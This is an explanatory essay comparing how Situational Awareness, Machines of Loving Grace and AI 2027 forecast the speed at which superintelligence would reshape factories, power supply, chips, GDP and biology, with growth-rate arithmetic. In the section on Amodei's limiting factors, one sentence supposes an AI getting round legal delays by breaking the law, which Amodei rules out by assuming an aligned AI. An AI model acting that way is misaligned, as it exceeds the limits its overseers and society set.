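# How fast would superintelligence change the physical economy? Situational Awareness, Machines of Loving Grace and AI 2027 compared

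## The three texts and how to compare growth rates

Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but several people close to the leading AI companies expect one within a few years. Some of them have written about what they think it would do to laboratories, factories, power supply and national output, and three of these texts are widely read. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expects an explosion of industrial production. Dario Amodei (October 2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects biology and medicine to make about a century of progress in five to ten years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, depict factories making a million robots a month within about a year of superintelligence. All of these writers think superintelligence could come soon, but they disagree about how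 quickly it could then change anything physical.

### Who wrote them, and what for

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says this was because he had asked outsiders for comments on a safety document, which the company saw as a leak. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on strategy, and launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do roughly the whole range of human cognitive work. The series begins with trends in computing power, then describes a period in which AI automates AI research, and ends with a contest between the United States and China,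 with some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Industry matters to his argument because he thinks superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has a doctorate in biophysics and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic in 2021, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*. He wrote the essay partly to answer people who sometimes conclude that he is a pessimist because he talks a lot about the risks of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like if everything goes right, covering five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning.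 Amodei lists robotics, manufacturing and energy among AI's good applications but doesn't discuss them further, because he wants to concentrate on the areas with the greatest potential to improve human lives directly. Readers therefore have to infer his view of factories mostly from what he writes about experiments, clinical trials and poor countries, and his silence about robot production doesn't mean he expects it to be slow. He calls his predictions guesses, and himself an informed amateur on economic development.

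*AI 2027* is a story told in dated steps, with numerical estimates. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI governance researcher who wrote another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. The team says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that the story is not a recommendation. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (in which players act out governments and companies in a crisis) and comments from over a hundred people.

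AI 2027 is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The team wrote that ending first, then added a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

### What the form does to the forecast

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the team's modal year for AGI at publication, meaning the single most likely one, as they explained in a note of November 2025. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI even odds, were somewhat later. In a forecast with a long tail, 2027 can be the most likely single year even though most of the probability falls on later years. The story has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer but faster and more cheaply, arrive in March 2027. Lifland's median for this at publication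 was 2030.

Adding detail also makes a story less likely to be entirely right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of coming true, all ten come true about one time in nine. So one wrong detail does little damage to *AI 2027* as a forecast, unlike a wrong trend or a wrong idea of what causes what.

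AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as substantially better grounded than what follows, because that part mostly extends existing trends. For 2027, it says AI capabilities could plausibly progress up to about five times slower or faster than depicted. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The million robots a month come well after that date, so the part of the forecast that bears most on the physical economy is also the least secure.

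Amodei thinks powerful AI (his term) could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he asks only what happens in the five to ten years after it exists. A late arrival would therefore not count against his forecast, but nobody can test the forecast directly until powerful AI arrives.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* falls somewhere between the other two texts. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects superintelligence by the end of the decade, but he is arguing for action and doesn't predict when factories will open. Readers may want to know that he also had an investment fund to run and that Amodei has an AI company, though neither fact makes a forecast wrong.

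The interval between the arrival of the AI and each physical change is a better basis for comparison than calendar dates. If superintelligence comes in 2032, robots will arrive later than *AI 2027* predicts, but *AI 2027* could still be right about how quickly they follow superintelligence.

### Powerful AI and the two explosions

That interval depends on which AI it is measured from, and the definitions differ. Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can, and it can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment, and could in theory design new ones for itself. Millions of copies can run at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei summarizes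 this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks.

By definition, this is a lower bar than superintelligence, which *AI 2027* defines as much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The time between the two may be short. *AI 2027* uses Amodei's phrase for June 2027 in its story, six months before superintelligence arrives. It uses the phrase loosely, since OpenBrain is then running hundreds of thousands of copies rather than millions, and its best human researchers still contribute something. Even so, around six months is small next to Amodei's window of five to ten years, so the definitions cannot explain much of the disagreement about factories.

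An intelligence explosion is a rapid improvement in AI caused by AI doing AI research. Many copies of an AI system look for better ways to train AI, the improved AI is better at research, and the cycle repeats. Aschenbrenner thinks hundreds of millions of these systems could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimates that progress at more than five orders of magnitude, meaning that a given amount of computing could achieve over 100,000 times as much.

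A forecast of very fast growth, whether in robots or algorithms, is incomplete without a guess at how long the growth will last. *AI 2027* illustrates this with the cost of training a model of fixed ability. Suppose human researchers halve that cost every year. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. But *AI 2027* suggests it might halve only five to ten times in total before diminishing returns and hard limits stop it, so the rapid decline would last a few weeks.

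An industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, is rapidly accelerating growth in production once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. Today, a manufacturer who wants to double output needs more workers as well as more machines, and building a factory does not create workers. If robots can do all the work, including making robots, factories can produce their own labour, and owners can reinvest the output to keep expanding capacity. If the whole system takes a year to build a copy of itself, it doubles every year. If better designs then cut that to six months, growth accelerates. But the copying involves mines, smelters and building sites, so an intelligence explosion does not automatically bring an industrial one.

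### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually measure the size of an economy by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. They correct it for inflation before comparing years. Writers tend to give GDP growth in percent per year but growth in robots and computing as doubling times, so it helps to convert between the two.

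A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 20 years | 1.4 |
| 10% | about 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | about 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 |
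| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top row is roughly the pace of the world economy in recent decades. Dividing 70 by the growth percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time in that row, but in the bottom row it gives 0.7 years instead of one. Percentages become hard to picture when the doubling time is under a year. For example, doubling every six months is growth of 300% a year.

Much smaller differences in growth count as large in ordinary economic policy. Amodei passes on a remark that an extra 1%, or even 0.5%, of productivity growth a year would transform the projections for Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for the old. He also gives GDP per person as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, a ratio of 37.5, or a little over five doublings. At 3.5% annual growth, GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa would take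 about 105 years to reach the present American level. At 10% it would take 38 years, and at 20% about 20.

Some claims, such as a century of biological progress in a decade, have no economic growth rate because biology isn't measured in dollars. For comparison, an economy growing 2% a year multiplies its output by about 7.2 over a century. Compressing that growth into ten years would take about 22% a year, and into five years about 49%. Amodei does not claim this for GDP. He says he is less confident that AI can deliver economic growth than that it can invent technologies, because the economy involves so many human constraints.

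A million robots a month is a rate of production, so it also has to be compared with an earlier figure to show how fast the industry is growing. If production had been half a million a month six months earlier, the doubling time would be six months, but if it had been 900,000, the industry would be growing much more slowly.

### Four things that can be fast

"Fast" may describe scientific discovery, the number of factories and robots, measured GDP, or ordinary people's use of new technology. These can change at very different speeds, so someone who is right about one may be badly wrong about another.

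Discovery can run ahead of production. A laboratory may find a better battery years before anyone builds a plant to make it. Production can also grow without new discoveries, as when a country doubles its number of factories by copying designs it already has.

GDP doesn't track either of them exactly. Spending on new factories counts towards GDP as investment, so an economy that used most of its output to build more robots could have enormous GDP growth while households had little more to consume. A cheap cure for a common disease might barely raise GDP, or might even lower measured spending on health care, although most people would value it more than a new car. If robots become very cheap, a huge increase in their number can also add surprisingly little to GDP.

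Use by ordinary people is often the slowest of the four. Amodei distinguishes developing a cure from eradicating the disease, and says nuclear power and supersonic flight work but have had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. By contrast, he notes that mobile phones began as a product for the rich but soon became cheap enough for almost everyone. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain deliberately keeps its best systems for its own research and releases a cheaper, weaker version to the public in July 2027.

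We can therefore compare the texts by which of these four they predict will speed up, and by how much. Amodei's boldest claims are about discovery. *AI 2027* is most specific about factories and robots, and Aschenbrenner makes large claims about both industrial production and economic growth.

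## Situational Awareness (June 2024): data centres first, then an industrial explosion

Aschenbrenner expects two bursts of building. In the first, which he thought had already begun in 2024, ordinary utilities, chip makers and construction firms build enormous data centres so that AI companies can train better models. The second, the industrial explosion, starts only after superintelligence. He works out the first in some detail, down to the number of gas wells, but gives only a few paragraphs to the second, even though his largest growth figures are for that period.

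### The trillion-dollar cluster

A training cluster is a large group of connected chips on which a company trains a model. In section IIIa of Situational Awareness, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 and assumes that the largest clusters will keep growing roughly threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He measures their size in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. He assumes that worldwide AI investment will grow more slowly, about doubling every year.

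| Year | Largest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Its cost | Its power | AI investment worldwide that year | Power for all AI, as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
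| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

The power figures assume one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and networking. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what the United States produces. For the cost figures, Aschenbrenner assumes that computing per dollar improves by roughly 35% a year. Without that improvement, a cluster 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion instead of about $1 trillion. He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations. He also thinks a cluster of $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI, so his AGI forecast doesn't depend on the last row.

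He expects AI revenue to pay for most of this. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly doubled in six months, and a "very naive" extrapolation puts one big technology company's AI revenue at $100 billion a year by mid-2026. To make that figure seem more plausible, he notes that Microsoft Office has about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect about $140 billion a year.

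He also looks for precedents. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years, whereas $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027 would be about 3%. But British railway investment in the 1840s totalled around 40% of one year's GDP over the decade, and China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades. These comparisons make $1 trillion a year look feasible. They give less support to the $8 trillion in the last row, which is nearly 30% of US GDP on his figures, for a single technology (though other countries would pay for some of it). He says in a footnote that more than $10 trillion a year could become plausible if AGI substantially raised economic growth. So the last stage of the build-out may need some of the growth that AI is supposed to produce. Without that growth the build-out slows, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts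 the expected increase in spending after this decade at closer to 2% a year.

### Electricity, chips and permits

Aschenbrenner considers electricity the tightest constraint. American generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, and utilities had little spare capacity to sell. His solution is natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day, which could generate just under 150 GW, or 250 GW in more efficient combined-cycle plants. He estimates that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, and that 40 rigs could drill them in ten months. The number of wells looks too low, because at the output per well he assumes, 1,200 would fuel only 50 to 83 GW. But drilling twice as many would take only another ten months, so this doesn't weaken his argument much.

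Turbines are harder, as *Situational Awareness* admits. It puts the cost of 100 GW of gas plants at about $100 billion and says combined-cycle plants take about two years to build. However, the price doesn't show whether manufacturers can make that many turbines in time. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* raises the same problem for everything from copper wire to transformers. Suppliers would first need to build more factories, which are only worth building if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Many suppliers are old, low-margin companies that lost out in earlier booms, so they may not expand just because AI companies want to buy a lot this year. AI companies could perhaps persuade them by paying for the factories in advance, which would solve the problem, but more slowly and at a higher price.

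Aschenbrenner worries less about chips. In 2024 AI chips took up less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so there was room to divert capacity from other products. By 2030 AI alone would need about four times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity. TSMC would have to build dozens of plants at about $20 billion each, and with memory and packaging (the step that joins chips to memory) the total could exceed $1 trillion. TSMC had roughly doubled in five years and would need to expand at least twice as fast. Aschenbrenner suspects the biggest obstacle may be TSMC's caution, because the company expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year.

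Situational Awareness calls the barriers to building the data centres in the United States "entirely self-made". They are environmental reviews, utility regulation, slow approval of power lines, and the climate commitments of governments and technology companies. Together they can stretch a few years' work to a decade or more. Situational Awareness proposes using gas despite the commitments or, failing that, exempting projects from environmental review and having the federal government override local rules and free up land. A legislature can repeal a permit rule, unlike the time it takes to pour concrete. But people made these rules for reasons they still care about, so removing them isn't necessarily easy. Vaughan, a journalist who covers energy and technology, reports that power for the most ambitious data centres is arriving much more slowly than the announcements about them.

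### From AI research to robot factories

Everything so far uses human workers and existing industry. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Situational Awareness next describes AI automating AI research before almost anything else, because researchers read papers, write code and run experiments entirely on computers. Aschenbrenner estimates that by about 2027 companies could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers.

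Aschenbrenner expects progress to speed up far less than research effort, because the automated researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. A millionfold increase in research effort might make progress only about ten times as fast. He also allows a couple of years for AI to learn the last, most awkward parts of AI research. In his more cautious timetable, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by three times or more in 2027–28, and by ten times or more in 2028–29, which brings superintelligence.

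Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics next. He used to think that robots would hold everything else back, but he came to believe that the hardware was well on its way and the remaining problem was algorithms. Language models could learn from the internet, but there is no comparable collection of recorded movements for robots to learn from. Engineers therefore need cleverer methods, such as training in simulation, and he expects millions of automated AI researchers to find them.

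*Situational Awareness* expects factories, which people run today, to change in two steps. First AI takes over management and directs the human workers, and then robots replace the workers. The first step matters for speed because AI can start improving physical production before good robots exist. A later essay, *The industrial explosion*, describes the same sequence and adds estimates. AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, after which robot factories could copy themselves about once a year.

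Aschenbrenner gives no such numbers, but he thinks robots might delay the industrial explosion by "a few years", and no longer, while AI solves the algorithms, engineers test machines in the real world and people build the first large batches. If superintelligence arrives around 2029, that puts the robot factories in the early 2030s.

Situational Awareness covers factories in less detail than software. For AI research, it identifies computing power as the scarce input and estimates how much this scarcity reduces the effect of the extra research effort. It makes no similar estimate for mines, smelters or machine tools, and doesn't say how long a robot factory would take to build another one. Its estimate of "a few years" may be right, but it covers only the time until robots can build factories. The growth rate after that depends on how fast they build them.

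### A century of technology in a decade

Aschenbrenner also expects technology in general to advance about ten times as fast. A billion superintelligent scientists and engineers, helped by robot technicians, could do the next century's research in a few years. He expects the 2030s to bring progress "across science and technology" like that of the 20th century squeezed into less than a decade. At that pace, people would have gone from doubting that flight was possible to landing on the Moon within a few years. Amodei predicts a similar compression, but only for biology and medicine.

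Aschenbrenner estimates that a millionfold increase in AI research effort would produce only a tenfold increase in progress. In most of engineering, progress would be limited by tests on real objects rather than by computing. He expects robots to run these tests at least ten times as fast as humans, and calls even this the "slow version" because superintelligence would do as much as possible in simulation. He mentions AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it isn't a clear case of simulation replacing physical work. In fields without such data, somebody would have to collect it first, and a tenfold speed-up would depend more heavily on the robots.

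### From 30% a year to several doublings

Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach 30% a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". That range is much wider than it sounds. At 30% a year, an economy becomes about 14 times as large in ten years. At two doublings a year, it would become about a million times as large, which is hard to take literally, and he doesn't say how long such growth could last. In his chapter on competition with China, he makes the more modest claim that growth in the tens of percent is plausible.

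Situational Awareness illustrates the idea with self-replicating robot factories that quickly cover the Nevada desert. Nevada covers about 286,000 square kilometres, so a factory complex of one square kilometre would need about 18 doublings to fill it. That would take nine years at two doublings a year, or 48 years at 30% annual growth.

He says such growth follows fairly straightforwardly from economists' models. One report he links to, Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, finds that growth models typically predict an explosion if capital can replace labour very effectively. Critics such as the Foundation for American Innovation, in *The limits to explosive growth*, object that small changes in the assumptions about diminishing returns remove the explosion. Either way, the models describe an economy in which machines can do essentially all the work and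 people allow them to.

### What earlier growth modes can tell us

Aschenbrenner also argues from history, using a table of how long the world economy took to double in each of its main phases. The last column here is the ratio between each doubling time and the one before.

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | |
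| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 |
| Science and commerce | AD 1730 | 58 years | 15 |
| Industry | AD 1903 | 15 years | 4 |
| Superintelligence? | AD 2030? | ? | ? |

He based it on work by the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted a series of exponential curves to two million years of estimated world output. The table is good evidence against treating growth of a few percent a year as a law of nature. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have badly underestimated growth over the next three hundred.

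Past growth modes give very little idea of how fast a new one would be. If the next step were as small as the last one in the table, the economy would double about every four years, or grow 19% a year, well short of Aschenbrenner's 30%. If it were as large as the step from hunting to farming, the economy would double every three weeks. Hanson's own estimates vary similarly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) suggests a doubling time between one month and four years. His 2000 paper, in a version that treats everything since farming as a single industrial mode, finds that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than its predecessor. He takes this to "weakly" suggest that the next doubling time would be measured in days. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether one counts three past modes or four.

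The timing is equally uncertain. By the table's dates, hunting lasted between eight and nine doublings, farming between seven and eight, and science and commerce only three. Industry will have had about eight and a half by 2030, but that doesn't show that a new mode is due, because the earlier modes varied in length and three completed modes are too few to establish a rule.

The data are also poor. Nobody recorded output for most of this period, and Hanson relied on a series that the economist Brad DeLong made by joining modern output statistics to much older population estimates. The idea of separate modes is open to question too. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says it is undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution, but that this could be continuous acceleration instead of a jump to a new mode. The world economy has lately taken about 20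 years to double, not 15. A long-run growth study published by Coefficient Giving says earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but its author thinks nobody can be sure this one will.

Finally, the table doesn't connect the next mode with AI. Aschenbrenner has to rely on his argument about robots replacing labour to make that connection, and if that argument is right, the table adds little to his case.

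### Regulation, resistance and military competition

Aschenbrenner accepts that society could slow this down. Regulations might require lawyers and doctors to be human even when AI is much better at their jobs, and people may prefer human nannies. He is also sure that some people will resist the rapid spread of robot factories. All of this would hold back GDP. But he expects an industrial explosion wherever people remove the barriers they created, and he thinks competition might force them to do so for military production.

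This is a good argument for rapid growth in weapons factories, but whether it supports 30% growth in the whole economy depends on their share of that economy. A sector adds to real GDP growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If military production accounts for 3% of spending and doubles every year while everything else grows by 2%, the economy grows by about 5%. For the economy to grow by 30%, the sector that doubles every year would have to account for about 29% of spending. The military share doesn't have to rise with output, because if robots halve the price of drones, a government can buy twice as many for the same money.

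A major war could bring that about. Aschenbrenner notes that the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP in the Second World War. Without such a war, the explosion would have to spread to civilian industry, and there is some reason to think it would. Drones need steel, chips and electricity, so a government that wanted billions of them would have to free mines, power plants and transmission lines from the same rules, and civilian companies could then use those too. But mines and power lines are among the things people most often object to having nearby, so the argument holds only if competition overcomes resistance where it is strongest.

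The evidence for Aschenbrenner's prediction that barriers will be removed is mixed. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, found that constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were tightening in the United States even as China tried to close the gap in AI computing. But The Information reported that Williams, a company building gas plants for data centres, had cited the AI race in asking Congress to reform permitting, and that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to do so and sent it to the Senate. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This counts against Aschenbrenner here, because the removal of barriers is a political prediction.

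Competition might also favour a different country from the one Aschenbrenner hopes for. He says himself that China is better at building, having added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Forethought's podcast interview *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. If so, growth could explode in a country with few barriers and stay fairly ordinary in countries that kept theirs.

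Aschenbrenner's military conclusion could still hold despite most of this. He imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, which a country could produce even if only the relevant factories and their suppliers grew explosively. But he also predicts that within a decade at most, the leading country's GDP would "trounce" that of its rivals, which would require explosive growth in much of the civilian economy as well.

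## Machines of Loving Grace (October 2024): what limits very capable AI

Aschenbrenner wrote little about what might slow down physical production after superintelligence, but Amodei's essay is mainly about limits of that kind. He asks what would still take time once intelligence is abundant, and takes most of his answers from biology, his former field.

Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that an AI smarter than humans would transform the world within days, because it would build a still smarter AI and solve every engineering problem almost at once. The other is that it would achieve very little, because real-world data and social habits already set the pace of progress. In a podcast interview, which Fridman published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that people who expect change within days write down a simple equation in which models build faster models, and forget that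 making faster hardware is part of the cycle and takes a long time.

Amodei had more sympathy for the sceptics. Computers and the internet raised productivity less than people had hoped, and he had watched large companies and governments adopt AI slowly. But he had also repeatedly seen a few people inside them who understood the technology argue for it and win, helped by fear of falling behind a rival. He therefore expected change to take five or ten years instead of fifty or a hundred, though he called this "just an instinct".

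### Planes, pilots and intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, when all other inputs stay fixed, the marginal return to that input. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 60 pilots, and each plane needs one pilot, then 40 more pilots would put 40 more planes in the air. Pilots added after that would put up no more planes, so their marginal return would be zero even if they were as good as the others. In practice, extra pilots could fly the same planes in shifts, so they would still add something. Similarly, most of the limits Amodei describes reduce the marginal return to intelligence without bringing it to zero.

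Amodei wants people to think about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. A mathematician needs little except intelligence to prove a theorem, so a much smarter AI could do far better. But a cell culture grows at the same speed however smart the researcher is. Amodei says the closest economic research he knows of is on general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the less visible investments firms make to use them. Economists have since modelled such bottlenecks more formally.

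### The five limiting factors

The first limit on Amodei's list is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time, and scientists often have to run them in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. A project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum length, however intelligent the people or AIs running it. He thinks the same is true of hardware, materials science and anything that involves communicating with people. The speed of the outside world would also limit how fast AI systems could learn by acting in it.

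The next limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Amodei's third factor is intrinsic complexity. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects pulling on each other by gravity. This motion is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error in a forecast doubles every week. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only ten weeks, because 1,000 is about ten doublings, and measuring it a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only twenty. Amodei told Fridman that the economy may be similar, and that if humans can predict it one quarter ahead, a vastly smarter AI might predict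 it a year ahead.

Human constraints also slow change, including laws on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says these have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and "even elevators". In an interview of early 2026, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he also said that large companies adopt Anthropic's programming tool later than small ones because they first need approval from their lawyers and security staff. He still expected change to be "extremely fast, but not instant".

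An AI could avoid some of these delays by breaking the law, but Amodei assumes an aligned AI, one that does what people want and wouldn't want to harm them. He also thinks a new technology on this scale needs democratic legitimacy. So this limit is partly a condition he sets for a good outcome, unlike a biological limit such as the time a cell takes to divide.

Physical laws are the last limit. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. These limits are absolute, but they may be a long way off. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, estimated that an Nvidia chip uses roughly ten million times the minimum energy, so the energy limit leaves a lot of room for better computers.

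### How intelligence gets round the limits

Amodei expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" by these limits at first, but to find ways around most of them over time. Biologists might use AI to develop cell tests that replace slow animal experiments. Physicists could build instruments to collect data they lack. AI could help governments improve the clinical trial system, or help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy. It could also advance the science enough that researchers need fewer human trials.

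Complexity is harder to avoid, but Amodei told Fridman that a smarter investigator is better at finding the simple parts of a complicated system. He describes no way around physical laws.

Today's bottlenecks are therefore a poor guide to the pace of change ten years after powerful AI arrives. But most ways around them also take time. A bigger particle accelerator, for example, needs concrete, magnets and planning permission before it produces any data. Amodei says the key question is how fast all this happens and in what order, and he tries to answer it separately for each field.

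### The compressed 21st century

Machines of Loving Grace predicts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which it calls the "compressed 21st century". This assumes an AI that does the work of a biologist: designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods. An AI that only analysed existing data would achieve much less.

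The argument starts from a small number of discoveries that gave biologists better tools. Examples are CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and cheap genome sequencing. He estimates that there is about one such discovery a year and that together they arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

- A few researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches.
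- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it for general gene editing.
- Successful projects are often small and poorly funded, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint.
- Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

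These are good reasons to think that more intelligence would help, but they don't establish the figure of ten. People who know how CRISPR turned out can easily see a short route to it, and may underestimate how many other routes looked just as promising. The forecast also depends on his claim that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. If they instead accounted for half of progress, and the other half continued at its present rate, a tenfold speedup in these discoveries would make progress as a whole 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, which is only just within his range.

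Amodei expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle when drugs work better, because many trials are slow now due to drugs that barely work. A typical cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need many patients to distinguish that from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a good drug to take about a year from start to finish, and researchers to need "a few tries" to get it right. Three tries in a row would take three years, leaving two to seven years of his five-to-ten-year window for everything else.

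Amodei's reply is weaker for treatments against ageing, because they take decades to show their full effect. He thinks progress could double the human lifespan to 150 years, as life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. But he accepts that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths, often of children, which produced most of the earlier gain. He also says in a footnote that people might achieve the doubling within five to ten years without yet knowing that they had. Reliable biomarkers, measurements that show how fast someone is ageing, could let researchers find out sooner, and he guesses that these may be what they need most.

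He forecasts slightly more progress on cancer than a century of existing trends would bring. He thinks deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. Death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which over a century would leave about 13% of today's rate. At that rate, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. The gap is small for such a rough forecast, and a few very good treatments could easily close it. He applies the same compression to neuroscience, and expects cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness.

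Amodei also points out that although drugs are slow to develop, people generally use them once they exist, which is not true of many other technologies. Biology is therefore a poor guide to industries where a working technology may still face years of opposition.

### A fixed delay

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could bring 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he admits may sound absurd. But he is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one. These views seem to contradict each other, because 1,000 years of progress in a decade averages 100 years of progress per year.

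His explanation is that there is an unavoidable delay. Scientists have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times to learn things they couldn't have worked out by reasoning. Beyond that, they can do a great deal at once. A small model shows how this works:

time = fixed delay + work / speed-up

Here "work" means the years humans would need without AI. The numbers below assume a delay of 3 years and a speed-up of 200 times. Both values are illustrative, since Amodei gives neither for this case.

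| Work, in years of human progress | Fixed delay | Work / speed-up | Total time | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 29 times |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 125 times |

Ten times as much progress takes a little over twice as long. Even with an infinite speed-up, 100 years of progress would take at least three years. The two claims are therefore consistent, and Amodei's main forecast needs a much smaller speed-up. With the same three-year delay, a century of progress in ten years requires a speed-up of about 14, and a century in five years requires 50.

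The model works only if the delay stays the same as the amount of work grows. That is reasonable if most discoveries are independent, because their experiments can run at the same time. It seems less likely over 1,000 years of progress, since later discoveries would often need tools that earlier ones had produced, so the 1,000-year idea is much more fragile than the compressed 21st century. If the work came in four stages, each with its own three-year delay, the delays would add up to 12 years and the total time would be 17 years.

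Robot factories would face a similar problem if each generation had to build the next. Suppose a factory needs at least six months to build a copy of itself, however clever its designers are. Ten doublings would then take at least five years, because each has to finish before the next can start, whereas many laboratories can run separate experiments at the same time.

### Economic growth in poor countries

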